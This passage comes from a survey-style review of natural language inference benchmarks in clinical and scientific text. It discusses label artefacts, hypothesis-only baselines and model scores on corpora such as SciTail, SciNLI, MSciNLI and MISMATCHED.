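SOLAR also made a strange error with numbers. One report gives a treatment cycle of 21 days, but SOLAR accepted a statement that the cycle was 30 days. It also accepted 28 and 31 but rejected the other numbers tested between 26 and 34. The accepted numbers are all lengths of months, so the model was probably relying on a loose association between cycles and months. When the researchers changed the 21 in the report instead, SOLAR accepted the statement whatever the number was. This happened only when the prompt included the two solved examples, and a short list of fixed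 edits would probably not have revealed it.

Several teams created their own edited statements for training. Systems with additional training data did better on average, especially on faithfulness. But the organisers warn that a model trained on these kinds of edits may not work well on other kinds, a problem that also arose with HANS.

### Knowing a medical fact and using it

A model can fail a clinical item because it lacks the relevant medical knowledge or because it has that knowledge but doesn't apply it. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate these causes. They wrote templates for four families of reasoning and made ten items from each, this time with all three NLI labels. For every item they also wrote two probes, one true and one false, to test directly for knowledge of the fact or principle the item requires.

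One premise describes a woman with severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The statement is that the treatment should control her blood sugar, lower her risk of heart disease and protect her kidneys. The true probe is that this dose is unsafe for her because it greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the false probe is that the dose is acceptable.

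The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2 3B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered every item ten times with a direct prompt and ten times with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The percentages below are averages over the six models and both prompts.

| Family | Example | Label | Items correct | Probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Eight of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment, with no comparison group. The statement says that the drug speeds healing. | Contradiction | 46% | 93% |
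| Compositional grounding | The metformin case above | Contradiction | 5% | 96% |
| Epistemic verification | Symptoms and a urine test indicate an infection, but the doctor suspects a pulled muscle. The statement says that the patient has an infection. | Entailment | 24% | 93% |
| Risk state abstraction | Twenty of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and three had heart attacks. The statement says that the pain was the highest risk. | Contradiction | 9% | 86% |

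The overall average on the items is 21%, although the paper's summary gives 25%. Step-by-step reasoning added only about three points. The most common label made up about 87% of a model's ten answers to the same item, so the errors weren't random.

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models encode the facts but lack the structured internal representations needed to combine them, and that scaling alone won't supply these. Some of the printed answers do show poor reasoning, which would be serious in a system that might advise a doctor. One accepts that injection-site pain was the highest risk because it had the highest percentage, and another treats pneumonia as ruled out because it is unlikely.

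The scores are much weaker evidence for the general conclusion. Average scores are below chance for three of the four families. The o3 model got none of the compositional or risk items right with either prompt, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is far smaller and did worse on the probes, scored about 26% on risk. When a model as strong as o3 gets every item wrong, it may be using the labels differently from the people who wrote the test.

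The wound example has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the drug sped up healing. The statement is therefore neutral by the paper's own definition, but the template labels it "contradiction". The authors praise a model for answering "neutral" here, which the template would mark wrong. In the metformin example, "contradiction" is also debatable, because a drug can be dangerous for a patient and still lower her blood sugar.

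Every causal and compositional item is labelled "contradiction", so a program that always gave that answer would score 100% on both families. The main prompt doesn't define the labels or specify whether the model may use medical knowledge, while the prompt for the probes includes an instruction to use "established medical knowledge". The probes also allow only two answers, and they state the consideration that the model has to identify unaided in the main task. The gap between 21% and 92% therefore reflects several differences between the tasks.

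### Whether larger or newer models would do better

The choice of models makes this a poor test of scaling. A direct test would compare models of different sizes trained the same way, as Madaan and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 on general NLI. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come close to such a pair here, and OpenAI hasn't published their sizes. With ten items per family, one badly written item can also change a score by ten points. The authors acknowledge that their conclusions are "indicative rather than definitive".

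Their follow-up, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives further reason for doubt. It doubled the items to 20 per family and gave four of the models written rules for each family. Under these rules, the model should look for a comparison group when judging causal claims, and check the drug, dose, schedule and diagnosis together when judging treatments. The table compares ordinary step-by-step prompting with a version in which the researchers told the model each item's family.

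| Model | Causal | Compositional | Epistemic | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% → 90.0% | 8.0% → 60.0% | 24.5% → 75.0% | 30.5% → 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.2% → 90.0% | 26.3% → 90.0% | 31.5% → 80.0% | 31.5% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 95.0% | 7.2% → 50.0% | 32.0% → 65.0% | 31.2% → 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.7% → 75.0% | 0.0% → 25.0% | 10.3% → 60.0% | 25.5% → 30.0% |

When Gemini had to identify the family itself, it scored 98.0% on causal items and 48.0% on compositional ones. The risk scores in the table may be too low. For three of the models, accuracy on risk falls by exactly half between the first answer and the final one (from 100% to 50% for DeepSeek R1), which looks more like a recording error than an effect of the method.

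These models could evidently do much of the reasoning once the prompt made the task clear. The authors now say that the limit is whether the prompt separates the kinds of inference, not the models' capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of an architectural deficit. GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4o-mini was also clearer when both had the rules, with GPT-4o doing better in all four families.

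The improvement doesn't prove general skill in clinical reasoning, though. The rules match the templates closely, and one rule is that an unsupported causal claim counts as a contradiction. A model can use that rule to learn the test's labelling convention without getting better at judging trials. A fairer experiment would define the labels for every model, include safe doses and properly controlled trials so that the correct answer varies, and have several doctors check the labels.

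Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so neither shows how the stronger models of 2026 would do. Some newer models do well on MedNLI, where many pairs also require combining medical facts, but that corpus doesn't separate the four kinds of reasoning.

### Matching patients to trials

Deciding whether a patient can join a trial is a practical use for this kind of inference. The system has to compare a description of the patient with the trial's eligibility criteria, and a single exclusion can outweigh several criteria that the patient meets. *Am I eligible?* (2025) tests this with NLI4PR, a corpus built from patient profiles in an existing collection for clinical trial search and trials for which those patients are either eligible or excluded. The researchers rewrote the profiles by hand in the language a patient might use.

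Several open language models reached F1 scores between 64.7 and 73.1 with the medical profiles, and between 56.5 and 71.8 with the patients' wording. The top score fell by only 1.3 points, which is encouraging for patients who want to search for trials themselves. The lowest score fell by about eight points, so everyday language seems to be harder for some models than for others. Even the best model makes many errors, and a patient who relied on it could miss a suitable trial or apply for one they are not eligible for.

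## Research papers and labels taken from linking words

For MedNLI and NLI4CT, specialists wrote statements to fit a given label, and their wording partly reveals that label. Science corpora mostly avoid this problem by using existing sentences. The first such corpus, SciTail, uses school science questions. Later ones use pairs of sentences from research papers and take the label from the linking word, such as "however" or "therefore", that originally joined them.

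### SciTail and school science questions

Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, started with 3,234 multiple-choice questions from school exams and a crowdsourced collection. They built the corpus as follows:

1. Search a large collection of web text for the 40 sentences that best match the words of each question and its correct answer.
2. Have five workers judge whether each sentence fully supports the answer, partly supports it or is unrelated.
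3. Keep the sentences on which at least four workers agree. Label full support "entails" and unrelated sentences "neutral", and drop the rest.
4. Rewrite the question and answer as a statement, which becomes the hypothesis. The web sentence is the premise.

One hypothesis is "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes." A sentence about water moving through thin, hollow tubes in a tree's wood entails it. An instruction to cut plant stems and put them into tubing under water shares many words with the hypothesis but is neutral. The corpus has 27,026 sentence pairs from 1,834 questions. It has no contradiction label because the researchers rarely found a sentence that contradicted a correct answer.

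Nobody wrote SciTail's hypotheses to fit a label, so they have no giveaway word like "sleeping" in SNLI. But in the ten-corpus survey by Poliak and colleagues, a hypothesis-only model scored 66.6% on SciTail's test set, compared with 60.0% for always choosing the majority class. It scored the same on the development set, where the two labels are about equally common and the baseline is 50.4%. One possible reason is that some statements, such as definitions, are easier to find support for on the web. Each statement appears with about 15 premises on average, so a model could use its wording to guess how many of them support it.

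Word overlap also gives a clue to the label. On average, the premise contains 67% of the hypothesis's main words in entailed pairs and 48% in neutral ones, almost the same as in SNLI. A program that measured only overlap scored 70.6%, the same as ESIM. The best system Khot and colleagues tested, which checks each part of the hypothesis for support, scored 77.3%.

The hypotheses are nearly all true because they all come from correct answers. One is that cutting down forests leads to longer droughts, and its premise is about prairie plants replacing trees that died in a drought. The gold label is neutral, but a language model that accepts the hypothesis because it is a familiar fact may answer "entails".

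Small open models can do fairly well on SciTail without fine-tuning. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, report 87.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 86.4% for Gemma 2 9B, 74.6% for Phi-4-mini and 72.8% for Mistral 7B, each with its best prompt. They suggest that Llama 3.1 understands science better. The scores may instead differ because some models answer "entails" more readily than others. With no solved example, the share of pairs that Phi-4-mini labelled "entails" was 36 points away from the correct share, so at least 36% of its answers were wrong. One solved example of entailment halved that difference, although a single example can't teach a model much science.

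### How SciNLI gets its labels

Sadat and Caragea (2022), in *SCINLI*, wanted a test based on the language of research papers. Their corpus, SciNLI, has 107,412 pairs of sentences from papers on computational linguistics. The training labels come from a method called distant supervision, which uses a clue already present in the text in place of human judgment:

1. Find every sentence that begins with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "Thus" or "In contrast".
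2. Pair it with the sentence just before it.
3. Give the pair the label that goes with the phrase.
4. Delete the phrase, so that a model can't read the label from it.
5. For the neutral label, pair two sentences from different places in the same paper.
6. Discard pairs at random until all four labels are equally common.

The last column of the table shows how often experts who read only the two sentences chose the same label as this procedure.

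| Label | Relation between the sentences | Linking phrases | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | One compares, criticises or limits what the other describes | However, On the other hand, In contrast, On the contrary | 91.6% |
| Reasoning | The first gives a reason, cause or condition for the second | Therefore, Thus, Consequently, As a result, As a consequence, From here, we can infer | 74.6% |
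| Entailment | One generalises, specifies or restates the other | Specifically, Precisely, In particular, Particularly, That is, In other words | 82.3% |
| Neutral | The sentences are independent | None | 94.7% |

In one pair labelled "reasoning", the first sentence explains that a collection of learners' writing often has only one correction per sentence, which isn't enough for evaluation. The second originally began with "Thus" and now reads "we ensured that our evaluation corpus has multiple references".

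For the development and test sets, three experts labelled 8,044 pairs from papers published in 2020. They could also mark a pair as unclear. The researchers kept only the 6,904 pairs (85.8%) whose majority label matched the automatic one. Balancing the labels then left 2,000 pairs for development and 4,000 for testing.

If the checked pairs are typical, about one in seven training labels doesn't match what experts would choose, rising to about one in four for the reasoning label. Not all of these labels are mistakes, since a scientist who wrote "thus" probably did mean to draw a conclusion, but the reason may be three sentences earlier. The test set leaves out pairs with mismatched labels, so it is cleaner than the training set and probably easier than an unfiltered sample of scientific writing.

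A later study by the same researchers, *Co-training for Low Resource Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024), tries to reduce the effect of doubtful labels. Two classifiers first learn from 2,000 new pairs that people labelled. The method then tracks the probability each classifier gives each automatic label during training. A label with a consistently low probability is probably wrong, so it counts for little in later training.

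If a label's probability keeps changing, the label gets a high weight for one classifier and a low one for the other, so that they don't learn the same mistakes. For example, a label with an average probability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for one classifier and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for the other, before rescaling. The method raised macro F1 by about 1.5 points over ordinary training on SciNLI, though some of the gain may come from the 2,000 extra pairs.

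### What the second sentence gives away

The best model in the original study, a fine-tuned XLNet, had a macro F1 of 78.18%. RoBERTa and SciBERT (a version of BERT trained on scientific papers) scored within a point of it, and the differences were not statistically significant. BERT scored 75.2%, and a classifier based on words and overlap scored 47.0%.

With the second sentence alone, BERT's F1 was 54.6% and SciBERT's was 58.2%. Sadat and Caragea emphasise the drop of about 20 points and rightly conclude that a model needs both sentences to do its best. However, guessing among four equally common labels would score only 25%. BERT's accuracy was 55.4% with the second sentence and 75.4% with both, so the second sentence took it 60% of the way from guessing to its full score. The equivalent figure for BERT on SNLI is about 64%, based on the scores of 70.1% and 90.5% reported earlier. By this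 measure, the second sentence alone is nearly as useful for predicting labels in SciNLI as in SNLI.

The clues probably come from how scientists write. A sentence stating that something "has not been explored" sounds like an objection whatever came before it, and "we ensured that" sounds like a response to a problem. Unlike SNLI's clues, these are real features of the language, and a good reader uses them too. But a model that relies on them identifies the type of the second sentence without working out how it relates to the first.

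Some of the neutral pairs limit this shortcut because their second sentence comes from a pair with another label. It may sound like a conclusion or an objection although it has nothing to do with the first sentence. SciBERT did worse on these pairs than on neutral pairs that combined two random sentences.

### Whether this is still entailment

Under SNLI's definitions, most SciNLI pairs would probably be neutral. Researchers normally believe both sentences in a pair taken from their paper, so the second is rarely false given the first. A contrasting pair may describe two different projects. A reasoning pair may explain a decision, as with the corpus that has several corrections per sentence, but the researchers could have decided otherwise.

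Even the entailment label has a different meaning. It applies in either direction, and it also covers a second sentence that makes the first more specific, whereas adding a detail is the usual way to write a neutral hypothesis in SNLI. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same labels and gives an example from psychology. The first sentence reports that binge eating disorder in one or both parents was associated with their children's emotional and behavioural development. The second reports that a diagnosis in both parents had a direct effect on infants' emotional problems. The pair is labelled entailment, although the second finding does not follow from the first.

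This is a bigger departure from logic than the one Manning defended. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the phrase "entailment by democracy" for the usual NLI practice of accepting whatever most people accept. In SNLI, those people still judge whether the hypothesis is true, whereas in SciNLI they judge what role one sentence plays next to another.

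Sadat and Caragea based SciNLI's labels on theories of what makes a text coherent, and they present its contrasting label as an extension of contradiction. The ability to tell a reason from an objection is worth testing, since a reader who lacks it hasn't understood a paper. But SciNLI is better described as a test of how sentences connect in an argument, and a model could do well on it without being able to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

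SciNLI and SNLI therefore test different abilities, not one ability on harder and easier text. Sadat and Caragea trained the same LSTM-based network on five corpora and concluded that SciNLI is the hardest because the network scored low on it. Their comparison also ignores how many labels each corpus has and how common each label is. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the model's gain over the majority class by the largest possible gain.

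| Corpus | Labels | Majority class | Network's accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 34.3% | 80.7% | 71% |
| SciNLI | 4 | 25.0% | 61.4% | 49% |
| MultiNLI matched | 3 | 35.5% | 65.7% | 47% |
| SciTail | 2 | 60.0% | 72.3% | 31% |
| SICK | 3 | 56.9% | 64.9% | 19% |

After the correction, SciNLI is about as hard for this network as MultiNLI, and SciTail and SICK are harder. Those two also have far fewer training pairs, so even the corrected figures don't measure the difficulty of the text alone.

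### More fields of computer science

*MSCINLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024) applied the same method to papers on computer hardware, networks, software engineering, security and machine learning. The dataset has 132,320 pairs, 4,000 of them for testing. The best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, had a macro F1 of 77.2%.

The researchers tested transfer between fields by training RoBERTa on one field at a time and testing it on each of the others, including computational linguistics. At most, a model scored 2.9 points lower than the one trained on the field being tested. The model trained on networks papers did slightly better on hardware papers than the model trained on hardware. Training on SciNLI and MSciNLI together gave the best results on both, at 79.5% and 78.1%.

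These losses are much smaller than the 24 points that InferSent lost when Romanov and Shivade trained it on SNLI instead of MedNLI. But all six fields belong to computer science. Little changed except the source of the text, as in MultiNLI's mismatched test.

The researchers also hired three experts and three people with no background in the five fields to label a small sample. The experts averaged 89.3%, and the non-experts averaged 79.8%, only slightly above RoBERTa. A person can evidently label many of these pairs from their phrasing, without following the technical content, though the experts' lead of nearly ten points shows that knowledge of the field helps.

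The prompted models did much worse. With four solved examples, Llama-2 13B scored 51.8% and Mistral 7B 45.5%. Lappin cites these results as evidence that models remain far from human performance on inference across specialised fields. However, Llama-2 got its 51.8% when the answer options were definitions of the labels, and only 26.2% when they were the labels' names, so much of its difficulty was with what the labels meant. The fine-tuned models' scores also fell only slightly between fields, which doesn't suggest that they depend heavily on one subject.

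### Psychology, engineering and public health

Shaik and colleagues then extended the test beyond computer science with MISMATCHED, a corpus of 2,700 pairs, 900 each from psychology, engineering and public health. It has no training set, so models have to learn from computer science papers. The researchers hired separate annotators with relevant knowledge for each field, and again kept only pairs whose majority label matched the automatic one.

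The best model was SciBERT trained on SciNLI and MSciNLI together, with a macro F1 of 78.17%. XLNet's 78.18% on SciNLI is almost identical, but this is a coincidence, because the models, training data and test pairs were all different. The same SciBERT model scored 77.4% on the computer science tests, so it did no worse in the new fields.

Scientists often connect sentences without a linking word, and Shaik and colleagues used such pairs to add training data from the new fields. They used SciBERT to label neighbouring sentences of this kind, kept the labels it predicted with fairly high confidence, and trained a new model on those pairs before the usual training. This raised the score on MISMATCHED to 79.7%.

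| Test | Best model in the first study | With more training data | A prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciNLI | XLNet, 78.2% | RoBERTa, 79.5% | Phi-3, 61.4% |
| MSciNLI | RoBERTa, 77.2% | RoBERTa, 78.1% | Llama-2, 51.8% |
| MISMATCHED | SciBERT, 78.2% | SciBERT, 79.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 63.0% |

GPT-4o scored 62.7% on MISMATCHED with four solved examples and 50.3% with none. The fine-tuned models are far smaller, but they had learned how scientists use these linking phrases from more than 200,000 pairs, which show this far better than a one-line definition can. Phi-3 did worst on reasoning, with an F1 of 44%, compared with 70% on contrasting. All the prompted models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what models of late 2026 could do.

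Given only the second sentence, RoBERTa scored 54.6% on MISMATCHED and SciBERT 56.5%. As with SciNLI, both scores are more than twice what guessing would give, but Shaik and colleagues conclude from the drop in scores that their corpus has no hypothesis-only artefacts.

### Checking claims against papers in 2026

Recent models have done very well on the more practical task of checking whether a paper's evidence supports a claim. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry to the SciClaimEval competition that combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The entry reached 96.2% on the development set, scored by pairs of claims, and came first or tied for first in all four categories of the official test.

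Its score isn't comparable with scores for claims judged separately, because the system also used information about which claims belonged together. The team also found that the order of the released data revealed the labels, much as in MEDIQA 2019, and corrected for this.

### Scientific and clinical difficulties compared

Sadat and Caragea examined SciBERT's predictions for 100 SciNLI test pairs and found two main causes of error, missing technical knowledge and long sentences. According to the first sentence of one pair, BERT has far more parameters than it needs. According to the second, researchers can remove parts of BERT without making it worse. The second sentence states what the first implies, but SciBERT labelled the pair contrasting. To label it correctly, a reader has to know what parameters do and see that the second sentence supports the first rather than contrasting with it.

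The difficulty in MedNLI is more often in the premise's abbreviations and lab values than in the argument, which is seldom hard to follow because each hypothesis typically makes one short claim. SciNLI's sentences average about 26 words and are mostly complete sentences rather than clipped notes.

Training on specialist text helps with both scientific and clinical vocabulary. SciBERT beat BERT by 2.3 points on SciNLI and by 6.8 on MISMATCHED, where its largest gain was 9.3 points, in public health. In Wu and colleagues' tests, BioBERT beat BERT by only about one point on MedNLI, perhaps because the biomedical articles it was trained on contain few of the abbreviations doctors use.

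The best models now match MedNLI's labels about as often as a second doctor would, so many of the answers still marked wrong may be defensible. On MSciNLI, experts scored about 11 points higher than the best fine-tuned model, so more of that model's errors are probably real mistakes.

NLI4CT requires searching through long evidence, but none of the scientific corpora does. Checking a claim against a whole paper also requires this search. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that models trained on sentence pairs perform worse when the evidence covers several sentences or an entire document.
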